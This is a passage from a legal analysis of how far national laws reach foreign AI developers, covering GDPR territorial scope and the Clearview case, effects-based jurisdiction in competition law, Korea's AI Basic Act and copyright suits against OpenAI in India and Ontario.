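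The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, uses targeting to determine whose law governs, and it does not require a contract. It covers the processing of personal data, meaning almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person. A controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf.

A company with an office or subsidiary in the EU is subject to the GDPR for processing connected with that establishment's activities. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries. Article 3(2) is for companies with no establishment there. It extends the GDPR to their processing of data about people in the Union if the processing is "related to" either of two activities:

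1. offering those people goods or services, whether or not they pay
2. monitoring their behaviour, as far as it takes place in the Union

The first trigger adapts the *Pammer* test. Under the regulation's preamble, a website's accessibility is again not enough by itself, but languages, currencies and references to customers in the Union can be signs of an offer. In Guidelines 3/2018, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, gives the example of an Australian news app that accepts only subscribers in Australia. If a subscriber uses it on holiday in Germany, the app has not targeted people in the Union. By contrast, a chatbot that advertises to Germans is covered even if it is free.

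The Board notes that the second trigger, monitoring behaviour, does not expressly require an intention to target. But the Board thinks the word "monitoring" implies that the controller has a purpose in mind for collecting and reusing data about behaviour. Its examples include tracking cookies, CCTV and apps that report on a person's health. It does not think that all online collection of Europeans' data counts as monitoring.

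The United Kingdom kept the regulation after Brexit as the UK GDPR, with people in the UK in place of people in the Union.

### Processors outside the Union

The words "related to" extend the rule to companies that have not targeted anyone. The Board considers that only a controller can decide to target people in the Union, but that a processor abroad falls under the GDPR if, on the controller's instructions, it carries out processing related to that targeting.

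One of its examples is an American company whose health app records users' sleep, weight and blood pressure and gives them daily advice. People in the Union use the app, and the company stores their data with an American cloud provider. The GDPR applies to both companies for this processing, although the cloud provider has no dealings with the users. In another example, a Brazilian food company sells to customers in France, Spain and Portugal and has a second Brazilian company design special offers based on their past orders. The GDPR applies to the second company too.

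A processor has fewer duties than a controller. It must follow the controller's instructions under a written contract, keep the data secure, keep records and tell the controller about breaches.

### Clearview and its foreign clients

In the Board's examples, one company follows another's instructions. A British case tested whether the wording also covers a supplier that makes its own decisions. Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from public web pages, turns each face into a string of numbers and stores similar faces close together. According to the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the database held over 20 billion images in October 2022 and was growing by about 75 million a day. A client uploads a photograph and receives up to 120 likely matches, with links to the pages they came from.

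A few British clients tried Clearview's service between June 2019 and March 2020 and ran 721 searches. On 18 May 2022 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7,552,800 and served an enforcement notice. By then Clearview had no UK office and sold only to law enforcement and national security bodies outside the UK and the EU, and to their contractors. Its clients were in countries including the United States, Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic. Clearview appealed, arguing among other things that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction.

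The First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview on appeal in October 2023, though it accepted much of the Commissioner's case. It found that Clearview's clients monitored people's behaviour, because they used the results to work out where a person had been, what he was doing and whom he knew. In the tribunal's view, Clearview did not monitor anyone itself, since sorting faces by their numbers was a mathematical exercise that revealed nothing about behaviour. But the tribunal found that Clearview's processing was related to its clients' monitoring, because they could not have done it without the database and Clearview had no other purpose in building it.

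Clearview won because the GDPR does not apply to activities "outside the scope of Union law". The tribunal reasoned that policing by foreign governments was such an activity, and that Clearview's processing was therefore also outside the GDPR's scope. Barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, who write *The Data Brief*, remarked at the time that although Clearview's customers are foreign governments, Clearview itself is not.

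The Commissioner appealed to the Upper Tribunal, where three judges allowed the appeal on 6 October 2025. He succeeded on three of his four grounds.

The first concerned Clearview's clients. The judges held that the exclusion covers only matters that EU member states have kept for themselves, such as their national security, and does not cover foreign states. Everyone agreed that the Commissioner could not regulate foreign governments, because international law prevents it. But some of the clients were private contractors, and Clearview had not proved that they were exercising state authority.

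Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, argued that when a client uploaded a photograph, Clearview's work merged with the client's, so regulating the company would indirectly regulate foreign police. The judges found no authority for giving immunity to a private company that sells its services independently and is neither the servant nor the agent of a state.

The judges held that Clearview monitored behaviour. They compared its database with a CCTV camera in a hotel lobby, which monitors guests even if nobody watches the recording, because the hotel records them in case someone needs the footage. Clearview had likewise gathered and sorted the data so that clients could use it later. Its files on one man included police mugshots and images of him smoking, performing music, with a handgun tucked into his clothes, and apparently with his child, all ready before any client searched for him.

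The fourth ground, about the British trial customers, failed because the Commissioner had hardly pursued it before the first tribunal. The ruling therefore does not depend on whether Clearview ever had a customer in the UK.

The judges could have stopped at the third ground, but they also decided that the regulation would apply even if Clearview monitored nobody, because it covers a controller whose processing is related to monitoring by another controller. UK law therefore covers a US supplier whose database enables foreign clients to monitor UK residents.

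Proops had argued that only the party doing the monitoring should be covered, since courts presume that statutes do not apply abroad. In 2021, for example, the UK Supreme Court refused to let prosecutors compel an American company with no presence in the country to produce documents held overseas. The Upper Tribunal answered that Article 3(2) expressly applies abroad, so there was no reason to read it artificially narrowly. The provision is aimed at "the monitoring", whoever carries it out. Proops conceded that her client would be in "grave difficulty" if the case depended on the ordinary meaning of the words.

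Precedent gave the judges less support. In *Soriano v Forensic News* (2021), the Court of Appeal had read "related to" broadly in a businessman's suit against an American news site, but in that case the same people had collected the information and published it. The judges also relied on the Board's examples of processors, but accepted that Clearview's situation was different. A processor acts on instructions, so a court can fairly easily tell whose targeting it serves. Clearview made its own decisions, so the judges had to rely on how closely its work was connected with that of its clients.

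### Where "related to" stops

Clearview argued that the wide reading leaves foreign suppliers unable to tell whether British law applies to them, because almost anything can be related to something else. It could not see what clients did with the results, and it said clients' later use of them was too remote. It wanted the tribunal to require "the strongest possible connection". It also said that so few searches involved British residents that applying the whole regulation would be disproportionate.

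The judges replied that Clearview knew in general what its clients did, even if it did not know about particular searches, because it marketed the service as a tool for investigating people. The text does not require the strongest possible connection, and the first tribunal had found a close one anyway. They held that proportionality matters when deciding whether to impose a penalty, and how large, but not when deciding whether the regulator has jurisdiction, which requires no minimum amount of monitoring.

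These answers are convincing about Clearview, which built a database for one purpose and advertised that purpose. They give other suppliers less guidance, because the judges did not say how loose a connection can be. The rest of Article 3(2) sets one outer limit by requiring the supplier itself to process personal data about people in the territory. The company that stores Clearview's images does this, but the company that supplies electricity to its servers does not. Many suppliers of general tools fall between a storage company acting on instructions and a database built for investigators, and their position is unclear.

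The Court of Appeal may settle this. The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, according to the regulator's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (ICO, 2025). The court heard the appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026. According to Crane's *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (2026), the appeal concerns both the EU and the UK versions of the GDPR. Clearview maintains that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026). The judges do not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

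The charity Privacy International has intervened on the Commissioner's side. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) uses the charity's written argument to describe the three issues: whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its processing is related to its clients' monitoring, and whether it falls outside the law because it serves foreign states. The charity says that the appeal must fail if Clearview does the monitoring. The judges might then not need to decide how far "related to" extends, the issue of most interest to other suppliers.

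Clearview's British fine is not yet final, because the Upper Tribunal sent the case back for a new First-tier panel to consider whether the company broke the law and what penalty it deserves. British rulings do not bind courts in the EU, where Clearview has left several fines unpaid.

### A developer whose customers target Europeans

A woman in Germany types her symptoms and medicines into an AI assistant. The software firm that sells the assistant is a controller, and because it sells in German for euros, it is offering a service to people in the European Union. Its software passes her words to an AI developer that has no European office.

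If the developer handles the text only on the firm's instructions, it is a processor in much the same position as the health app's cloud provider. The GDPR applies to that processing whether or not the developer targeted Germany or knew where she was. In the United States, by contrast, the same developer would have a good chance of avoiding a suit in her home state. In Europe it gains nothing by not asking its customers where their users live, and it can ask when they agree the written contract that the GDPR requires between controller and processor.

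The developer may also keep her words for its own purposes, such as improving its next model. It is then a controller for that use and will say that it has offered her nothing. *Clearview* is some help to a regulator here, since it shows that one controller's processing can be related to what another does. But that holding concerns monitoring. It would fit a product that scores employees' emails or tracks patients' habits better than an ordinary assistant, for which the relevant trigger is the offer of a service. Clearview had argued that the offer trigger catches only the company making the offer. The judges replied that the required connection need not be the same for offers and monitoring, and did not decide what it is for offers.

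The connection is also weaker on the facts because Clearview's database had no use except to help its clients investigate people, while a general-purpose model can draft a letter or debug a program for customers who are not monitoring anyone. A developer that advertised its model for tracking individuals would be much closer to Clearview.

The law firm Ashfords, in *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), considers the Clearview case important for the use of personal data in training models too. The Upper Tribunal's broad view of monitoring, which includes automated collection and sorting of data for later profiling, partly supports this. But Clearview organised its data by individual, which a developer collecting text to train a language model usually has no reason to do.

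The analogy fails on model safety, because the GDPR protects personal data and has no general rules on what a model can do. The Board stresses that Article 3 applies to particular processing activities and not to companies as a whole, so a developer can be subject to the GDPR for one activity but not another. A German regulator could examine how long the developer keeps the woman's words, who can read them and whether they are secure. It could not use the same power to ask whether the developer had tested, before release, if the model would give dangerous medical advice or help with a cyberattack. The EU regulates models as such through the AI Act, which instead applies when a model is placed on the market.

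The patient's own rights have the same limit. The GDPR lets people sue a controller or processor in the country where they live for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. If the developer failed to secure her medical details and they leaked, she could sue it in Germany. If the assistant gave her the wrong dose, she would need to rely on another law, because the GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate covers information about her, not advice about a medicine.

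Data protection law can still affect safety practices indirectly. A regulator can order a company to stop processing people's data, which for a chatbot may mean closing the service in that country, as Italy's regulator tried to do with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. More routinely, the security controls that protect users' messages on a server may also protect the model that runs there. But a developer could meet much of its duty to protect this data by deleting European users' messages quickly, without changing its testing or its model.

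## Jurisdiction based on effects

The woman in the example was hospitalized in state C. C may want its law to cover the developer for that reason alone, even if the developer never aimed at C's market, and the effects doctrine would allow it. Unlike the "effects test" from *Calder*, the doctrine determines whose law applies.

Courts developed the doctrine in competition law, because companies can agree in one country to raise prices in another. In the cases most similar to AI services, a cartel sold a part to a manufacturer abroad, and a finished product containing the part then entered the country claiming jurisdiction.

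### From Alcoa to a statutory test

In 1909 the US Supreme Court thought that the law of the place where a company acted should decide whether the act was lawful. *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), known as Alcoa, departed from that view. Aluminium producers from Canada and several European countries had set up a Swiss company that gave each of them a quota, and from 1936 the quotas covered sales to the United States. The US government sued the Canadian producer, among others. Judge Learned Hand held that a state can impose liability on foreigners for conduct abroad if the conduct has consequences at home that the state condemns. The conduct had to be intended to affect American imports and actually affect them, but once the government proved the intention, the company had to disprove the effect.

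Hand required intention as well as effects because almost any agreement to limit the supply of goods in Europe or South America might have repercussions in the United States. He thought Congress could not have meant to outlaw all such agreements, given the international complications.

In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court applied American competition law to London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, accused of agreeing to refuse cover for certain American risks, including pollution. The Court held that the law covers foreign conduct that was meant to produce, and did produce, a substantial effect in the United States. The reinsurers objected that British law allowed their conduct. Five justices saw no conflict, because British law did not require the conduct, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. Justice Scalia, writing for the other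 four, would have asked whether it was reasonable to apply American law to a business that Britain already regulated.

Congress had meanwhile written its own test into the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982. The Act first removes foreign trade, other than imports into the United States, from the scope of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute. It then brings conduct back if two conditions hold:

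1. The conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on trade within the United States, on imports, or on certain American exporters.
2. That effect "gives rise to" a claim under the Sherman Act.

The Supreme Court explained the second condition in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), about a worldwide cartel in vitamins. Companies that had bought vitamins in Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama wanted damages in an American court. The cartel had raised American prices too, but the Court assumed that the foreign buyers' losses were independent of those prices, and held that they could not sue. The effect in the United States must give rise to the plaintiff's own claim. Otherwise American courts would override other countries' decisions about how to protect their customers.

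### Implementation and qualified effects in Europe

The EU's Court of Justice avoided the word "effects" for decades. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), producers in countries such as Finland, Canada and the United States had coordinated the prices of pulp that they sold directly to European customers. The Court held that EU law covered them because they had implemented the agreement in Europe, wherever they had made it. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could escape the law by choosing where to meet.

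The EU's lower court went further in *Gencor* (1999). The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had blocked a merger of two South African platinum businesses, although South Africa's competition authority had not objected to it. The court upheld the Commission's jurisdiction because the merger would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in Europe. Lawyers call this the qualified effects test.

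The Court of Justice of the European Union endorsed an effects-based test for companies' market conduct in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017). The Commission had fined Intel, an American chipmaker, €1.06 billion for a campaign against its rival AMD. Part of the campaign involved Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker that took delivery of Intel's chips in China. Intel gave Lenovo rebates for buying all or nearly all its processors from Intel, and paid it to delay notebooks with AMD chips. Intel argued that jurisdiction depended only on whether the conduct was implemented in Europe, that it had sold Lenovo nothing there, and that the effects there were negligible.

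The Court replied that both tests serve the same purpose, to catch conduct outside the EU that harms competition inside it. Probable effects are enough to show foreseeability. Judges must look at a company's conduct as a whole, because the parts of a single strategy might each escape EU law if judged separately. The Court sent the case back for other reasons, and Intel later avoided most of the fine, but the ruling on jurisdiction stands.

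Advocate General Nils Wahl, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on the case, had recommended the opposite result on the Lenovo deals. The two delayed notebooks had projected sales of 5,400 and 4,250 units in one quarter across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Wahl accepted the qualified effects test but thought each type of conduct had to pass it separately. He also thought that Intel had not implemented anything in Europe, and that knowing Lenovo sold computers there was not enough. If a customer's later sales counted as implementation by its supplier, he reasoned, "almost any conduct" could fall under the Commission's jurisdiction. The Court did not rule on implementation because the effects test had already settled jurisdiction.

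The Court confirmed the test in February 2026, when it ruled on a cartel of cargo airlines. It upheld the Commission's power to punish the airlines for their prices on freight flown into Europe from elsewhere, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Court rejected Air Canada's argument that the Commission also had to assess the cartel's actual effects on the European market, according to Mondaq's *Air Canada v Commission*.

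### Screens and connectors inside other products

The two best-known component cases arose from a cartel in liquid crystal display panels, the screens in phones, televisions and computers. The panel makers were mostly Korean and Taiwanese, and most factories that used the panels were also in Asia.

Motorola sued the panel makers in the United States over three groups of panels, which Judge Richard Posner (2015) treated differently in *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corporation*. Motorola itself had bought about 1% of the panels in the United States, and it had a solid claim for those. Its foreign subsidiaries had bought the rest. They had put 57% of the panels into phones that never entered the United States, and Motorola had no claim for those panels. The dispute was about the remaining 42%, which the subsidiaries had built into phones abroad and sold to Motorola for resale to Americans.

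Posner was willing to assume that the cartel's effect on American phone prices was direct. The panels had passed through the subsidiaries' factories, but this was far from the "many layers" and a few last ripples that an earlier decision had ruled out. Motorola lost on the other condition, because the effect on American prices had not given rise to its claim. The claim arose from the subsidiaries overpaying abroad. Motorola had chosen to buy through companies under foreign law and had paid tax on that basis, so it could not treat the group as one company when it sued.

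American competition law also usually lets only the first buyer from a cartel claim damages. Posner explained why with a hypothetical phone. If the price of a panel rose from $10 to $12, the price of a $150 phone might rise to $152, an increase of 1.33%, and nobody could say whether Motorola would have lost sales or even gained from it. This rule applies only to damages claims, so the government can still prosecute component makers for the effect on American prices, and it had already won a conviction against AU Optronics.

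*Motorola* left open how close the link must be, a question Chief Judge Robert Katzmann had addressed a few months earlier in *Lotes Co. v. Hon Hai Precision Industry Co* (2014). Lotes, a Taiwanese company, made USB connectors in China and sold them to other Taiwanese firms, which assembled computers there for brands such as Dell and Apple. It alleged that a rival group, Foxconn, had promised to license certain patents free of charge and then used those patents to try to shut down Lotes's factories. Lotes argued that Americans would end up paying more for computers. The trial judge thought this effect too remote, largely because the connectors went into computers in China before anyone shipped them to the United States.

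The district judge had relied on the Ninth Circuit, which treated an effect as "direct" only if it was an "immediate consequence" of the conduct. The Second Circuit rejected that reading because an effect that was both immediate and substantial would always be foreseeable, so Congress would have had no reason to mention foreseeability. It held that "direct" requires only a "reasonably proximate causal nexus", a fairly close causal link, as the Department of Justice (2013) had urged. Outsourcing does not by itself break that link. Courts have to look at how the market works and at the commercial relationship between each pair of companies in the chain.

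Lotes lost anyway because the effect in the United States could not have caused its injury. It complained that Foxconn had pushed it out of the market, which had to happen before American prices could rise.

The Commission fined the same screen cartel in Europe. InnoLux, a Taiwanese panel maker, had subsidiaries outside Europe that built its panels into finished products, which the group then sold in the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU plus three neighbours. According to Wolters Kluwer's *EU judgment confirms potential of high cartel fines*, the Commission counted toward the fine panels that the makers sold to other companies in the EEA, and the value of panels that a maker's own group had built into products sold there. It left out panels sold to independent firms abroad that then built them into products for Europe, because it considered the fine already a sufficient deterrent.

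InnoLux argued that the Commission exceeded its territorial jurisdiction by counting its group's finished products towards the fine. The Advocate General agreed, but the Court did not. It held that the Commission had jurisdiction because the cartel had sold panels directly to independent buyers in the EEA (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court confirms the €288 million fine imposed on InnoLux*, 2015). Which sales counted towards the fine was a separate question. Excluding the finished products would give an advantage to groups with factories outside Europe.

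Covington's *The EU's Global Reach* (2015) calls *InnoLux* the European counterpart of *Motorola*. Posner treated the buyer and its subsidiaries as separate companies, while the European judges treated the seller and its factories as a single business. Both groups had chosen their own structure, and both lost when they asked the court to take the opposite view of it.

Neither case settles what happens when the intermediary is independent. The monitor company iiyama raised this question in the English courts, in claims over screens that had been sold outside Europe before reaching it. In one claim, the High Court judge found that the cartel had no immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU, according to Latham & Watkins' *Cartelised Products In or Out of EEA* (2018). The Court of Appeal allowed the claims to continue, as Brick Court Chambers' *Indirectness of sales is no bar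 to iiyama's competition claim* (2018) reports, but it decided only that iiyama had a real prospect of success. The Commission has long maintained that such indirect sales can give it jurisdiction, but has resisted using them to set fines, according to the law firm Steptoe's *To Infinity and Beyond*.

### When the firm in the middle matters

An independent firm between the seller and the market does not by itself break the causal link between the seller's conduct and its effects. Lenovo was independent of Intel, but Intel was paying it to keep AMD notebooks off the shelves, so Intel intended the effect in Europe. A manufacturer can also pass on a component's price rise more or less unchanged, transmitting the harm without adding to it.

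The link weakens when the intermediary's own decisions help cause the harm. This is a bigger problem for AI than for screens because a phone factory does not change what a screen costs, but a software firm can change what a model says by fine-tuning it, instructing it to sound like a doctor or removing a warning. If the software firm told the assistant to recommend doses, the developer has a good argument that the firm caused the injury. That argument is much weaker if the firm only passed on the woman's question and the model got the dose wrong.

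Suppose that C has a law on unsafe AI assistants and its courts borrow one of these tests to decide how far the law extends. The software firm sells in C, so any of the tests would cover it. The answers for the developer diverge:

| Test | Would C's law cover the developer? |
|---|---|
| *Alcoa*: intended and actual effect | Probably not, unless the developer meant its model to serve people in C |
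| Ninth Circuit: immediate consequence | No, because the software firm's product and sales come in between |
| *Lotes*: reasonably close causal link | Possibly, if the model itself produced the bad advice |
| *Wood Pulp*: implementation | Probably not, because the developer sold only to a firm in B |
| *Intel*: qualified effects | Possibly, if the effects across all its customers in C are substantial |

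The answer under *Wood Pulp* is the least secure. Intel delivered its chips in China, whereas the developer answers the woman's question while she waits, so C could argue that the developer performs part of its service in C. Wahl's opinion supports the opposite conclusion, because the software firm makes the sale in C. If the software firm were the developer's subsidiary, the *InnoLux* approach would treat the two as one business selling in C, which would remove the difficulty.

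Under *Intel*, C's main difficulty is showing that the effect is substantial, since one patient's hospitalization has little effect on a country as a whole. But C could argue that the developer's single decision to release the model without testing its medical answers affects C through every firm that builds on the model. The Court's instruction to look at conduct as a whole supports this argument. However, Intel had a deliberate plan to shut out a competitor, which a careless developer does not have.

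Where jurisdiction depends on foreseeable effects, a developer gains little by not asking its customers where their users are, because the test is what it could have expected. A company that sells API access to any business that applies can expect some of those businesses to have customers abroad. Under the American targeting cases, not knowing where the users are might defeat jurisdiction.

The woman is also better placed than Motorola was, because she was injured in C and is the kind of person C's law exists to protect. If the software firm lost business in B after the story came out, its position would be similar to that of Motorola's subsidiaries, and it would have to rely on the law of A or B.

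### Effects clauses in Korea and the United States

Competition lawyers developed the limits on effects-based jurisdiction over decades because the original statutes barely addressed territory. Some newer laws mention effects explicitly but omit those limits.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the clearest example of jurisdiction based on effects. Article 4 extends the Act to activities abroad that affect the domestic market or users, according to Chambers' legal guide. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also describes the Act as covering systems outside the country that affect its users or markets. Article 4 does not require the effect to be direct, substantial or foreseeable.

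If C is South Korea, the Act therefore applies to the developer as well as the software firm, and the woman's use of the assistant is probably enough. FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?* explains that the Act covers both companies that develop AI and companies that build it into products. Cooley reports that the operator of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations may have to manage the model's risks throughout its life, take measures to protect users, and report the results to the science ministry. These duties concern the developer's safety practices, which the GDPR barely regulates.

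The ministry can investigate breaches and order companies to stop or correct them, according to Chambers. FairNow gives the maximum fine as 30 million won, about $20,000, but the ministry planned to defer fines for at least a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2006, Congress amended its statute to cover practices in foreign commerce that cause, or are likely to cause, "reasonably foreseeable injury within the United States". The same section requires a direct, substantial and foreseeable effect for the FTC's competition powers, but it does not require directness for consumer protection. A foreign developer therefore could not easily escape jurisdiction by pointing to the software firm between it and an American user.

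For a practice to be unfair, the injury it causes must still be substantial. Consumers must also be unable to reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits must not outweigh it. The FTC has long treated careless data security as unfair, and it could try the same argument against a developer that released a model without adequate testing. The injured woman could not bring that case herself, since only the FTC can enforce the provision.

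The 2006 amendment also covers practices that involve material conduct in the United States, wherever the victims are. If A is the United States and the woman lives in Brazil, the FTC could act against the developer for what it did in California and could seek repayment for foreign victims. Jurisdiction then depends on the developer's domestic conduct, which is much easier to prove than a chain of effects through a foreign software firm.

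### A service available everywhere

The main objection to effects-based jurisdiction is that a service available everywhere has effects everywhere, and so falls under every state's law. Wahl noted that more than 100 competition authorities already claim jurisdiction over anticompetitive conduct. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for each jurisdiction, so it would tend to follow the strictest rules or withdraw from small markets. People would then either live with choices that another country's parliament made or lose the service. In the subtitle of *Extraterritorial Application of EU Competition Law*, Çorlu asks whether the EU has become the "new standard-bearer of legal imperialism".

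The usual reply is that the law sets thresholds. Competition law requires effects to be "substantial" and "foreseeable", but judges apply these terms case by case, and in *Intel* a few thousand computers were enough because they belonged to a larger campaign. Korea instead attaches thresholds to particular duties. Its computing threshold spares small developers the heaviest duties, but it measures the size of the model rather than how much the model matters to Koreans. A developer above the threshold is covered even if it has only fifty users in Seoul. The Act uses a better measure for its duty to appoint a local representative, which can depend on the number of daily users in the country.

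Comity, the respect that states show for each other's laws and interests, is a less dependable limit. The justices relied on it in *Empagran*, and Posner thought that Motorola's suit would interfere with other countries' right to regulate their own economies. He also quoted with approval the view that private plaintiffs, unlike governments, often bring such cases without weighing foreign sensibilities. On that view, a regulator should have more freedom to apply an AI law abroad than someone suing for damages.

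A court that follows *Hartford Fire* will see no conflict if a company can obey both laws. A developer usually can, by following the stricter one, because no country requires it to skip a safety test. A conflict would arise if, for example, one state ordered it to keep users' conversations and another ordered it to delete them. The EU's Court of Justice was no more lenient in *InnoLux*, where it held that the Commission need not take account of penalties imposed outside the EU, even if two authorities fine a company over the same screens.

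American courts also presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court set out a two-step test. Judges first ask whether Congress clearly indicated that the provision applies abroad. If not, they ask whether the conduct the provision focuses on took place in the United States. The EU and 26 of its member states had sued the tobacco company under an American racketeering law over an alleged scheme to launder drug money through cigarette sales. The Court found that parts of the law apply abroad, but that private plaintiffs must show an injury within the United States.

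The Court moved further away from effects-based jurisdiction in *Abitron Austria v. Hetronic* (2023). Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for heavy machinery, had won about $96 million from foreign companies that used its trade marks, mostly on sales outside the United States. All nine justices set the award aside, but they disagreed on the test. The majority required the infringing use itself to take place in the United States. Justice Sotomayor and three others would have applied an effects test, under which the law covers foreign sales that are likely to confuse American consumers.

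The American presumption against extraterritoriality protects foreign developers against federal statutes that are silent about territory, and it lets them argue that their conduct took place where they trained or ran the model. It does not help them against the FTC, because Congress expressly extended the agency's authority to foreign practices in 2006. It also does not bind Korean courts, and Article 4 leaves little room for a similar presumption there.

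## Whether local law follows a model back to training abroad

Copyright suits have most often required courts to decide how far a country's law covers a developer's conduct before it releases a model. Treaties oblige most countries to protect each other's authors, but each country's copyright statute generally covers only copying within its own territory. To train a language model, a developer collects and stores enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright, and OpenAI does this on servers in the United States. A foreign publisher that sues OpenAI at home therefore has to explain why its country's law covers copies made in the United States. The woman in hospital would have a similar problem if she complained that the developer had never tested its model's medical answers.

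As the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman stresses, a court's power over the defendant (adjudicative jurisdiction) and the territorial scope of the statute (prescriptive jurisdiction) are separate questions. A publisher can therefore win on the first and still lose on the second.

### A chain that begins in India

The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court, claiming that OpenAI had copied and stored its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT (the training claim) and that ChatGPT reproduced the articles in its answers (the output claim). ANI asked for an interim injunction, an order restraining OpenAI until the trial. Justice Amit Bansal's judgment of 24 July in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OPCO LLC* (2026) deals with that request.

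OpenAI argued that ANI had to establish jurisdiction for each claim separately, and that the Indian Copyright Act could not apply to training that took place entirely abroad. The court's two independent advisers disagreed on this point. Adarsh Ramanujan thought training had to be considered as a whole, including accessing data from India and sending it out of the country. Professor Arul George Scaria sided with OpenAI because he thought taking data from India did not bring training elsewhere under Indian law.

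Bansal readily found that he had jurisdiction. India's Copyright Act lets a copyright owner sue where it has its business, and ANI's head office is in Delhi. Since *Walden*, American courts have not given a plaintiff's own ties to the state that much weight. Bansal also noted that OpenAI admitted offering its services across India, and that ChatGPT had produced the disputed answers there in response to ANI's own prompts.

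The harder question was whether the Act covered the training. Bansal accepted that the Act has no force outside India. But he called storage on American servers "a terminal step in the chain of events" that began with access to the articles from India, and held that he did not have to examine that step alone. Otherwise, he reasoned, infringers could evade Indian law by moving that step abroad. He also declined to separate the two claims, because the answers that appeared in India depended on the training.

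The precedents he cited give this reasoning limited support. In *Blueberry Books* (2016), the judges refused to accept on Amazon's word alone that any infringement took place in the United States, but they did not hold that Indian law covers copying done there. In *Neetu Singh* (2022), Telegram kept its servers in Singapore, but its users were circulating pirated course materials in India. OpenAI's training data never circulated in India, so that case fits the output claim much better than the training claim.

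The argument about evasion depends on something unlawful having happened in India. Reading a web page does not infringe copyright, but making a copy can. If a crawler, the program that collects pages for a developer, runs on a machine in Iowa and requests an article from Delhi, the new copy is made in Iowa. On this view, OpenAI had no Indian infringement to move offshore. ANI's best reply is Ramanujan's, that sending the work out of India is itself part of the copying. Even then, the work has to be sent from India, and a Delhi publisher may well keep its website on a foreign cloud. Bansal's analysis of jurisdiction did not consider which country's servers held ANI's web pages.

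The evidence raises another difficulty. OpenAI had stopped collecting training data for GPT-4 in April 2022 and for GPT-4o in April 2024, as AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) explains, and ANI's examples concerned articles it published later. The models could not have learned those articles in training. Bansal thought ChatGPT had probably found them by searching the web when ANI typed its prompts, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. He had kept the two claims together because outputs depend on training, yet the outputs in front of him apparently did not. A court can decide jurisdiction on what the plaintiff alleges, so this is not strictly a contradiction, but OpenAI could use it on appeal.

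According to Live Law's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, future disputes are likely to focus on live retrieval, which ANI did not press as an argument. A publisher that based its claim on live retrieval would have less need to follow the model back to its training, because the system fetches the article while an Indian user waits for the answer.

### Indian law applied, and OpenAI won

Bansal applied the Indian statute and refused the injunction. He held that storing articles during training engages the owner's exclusive right to reproduce them, even if the storage is temporary. But the Act allows fair dealing with a work for "private or personal use, including research", and he thought training probably qualified. He reasoned that the use was private because only the models had access to the stored text, and he saw no reason to limit research to humans.

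ANI's own conduct counted against it. It could have blocked OpenAI's crawlers but had not, and in October 2024 it had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million, which suggested that money would adequately compensate it if it won at trial.

Bansal therefore sided with ANI on jurisdiction but with OpenAI on liability, though other plaintiffs may have stronger facts. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* points out that ANI's articles were freely available on its website, and that Bansal did not decide whether the defence covers pirated or paywalled copies. The law may also change. In December 2025 an Indian government department proposed a compulsory licence for AI training, with royalties for copyright owners, according to AZB & Partners. If Parliament adopted something similar, Bansal's chain might determine whether a developer in California has to pay.

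Both sides have appealed. ANI is challenging the refusal of the injunction, and the Delhi High Court issued notice on its appeal on 15 September 2026 (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal Against Denial Of Interim*). On 21 November OpenAI asked the court to rule that Indian copyright law cannot cover training on servers abroad (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI*). It argues that merely accessing content does not breach copyright (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Asks Delhi High Court to Rule Indian Copyright Law Can't Cover*). The court listed OpenAI's appeal for 5 December.

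Bansal's finding is tentative in any case. He held only that "it cannot be said at this stage" that applying the Act to training would be extraterritorial, and added that nothing in the judgment would affect the final outcome.

### Ontario's connecting factors

The Ontario Superior Court took a more cautious course in *Toronto Star Newspapers Limited v OpenAI Inc*, decided on 7 November 2025 (Wolanski and Taillieu, *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*). Six Canadian news organisations, including the Globe and Mail and the public broadcaster CBC, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, bypassing technical protections, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, according to *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)* by their law firm, Lenczner Slaght.

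OpenAI asked Justice Kimmel to throw the case out or send it elsewhere. Under the test that the Supreme Court of Canada laid down in *Club Resorts v. Van Breda* (2012), a court can presume that it has jurisdiction if at least one recognised factor connects the dispute with the province. In cases about wrongs outside contract, the main factors are:

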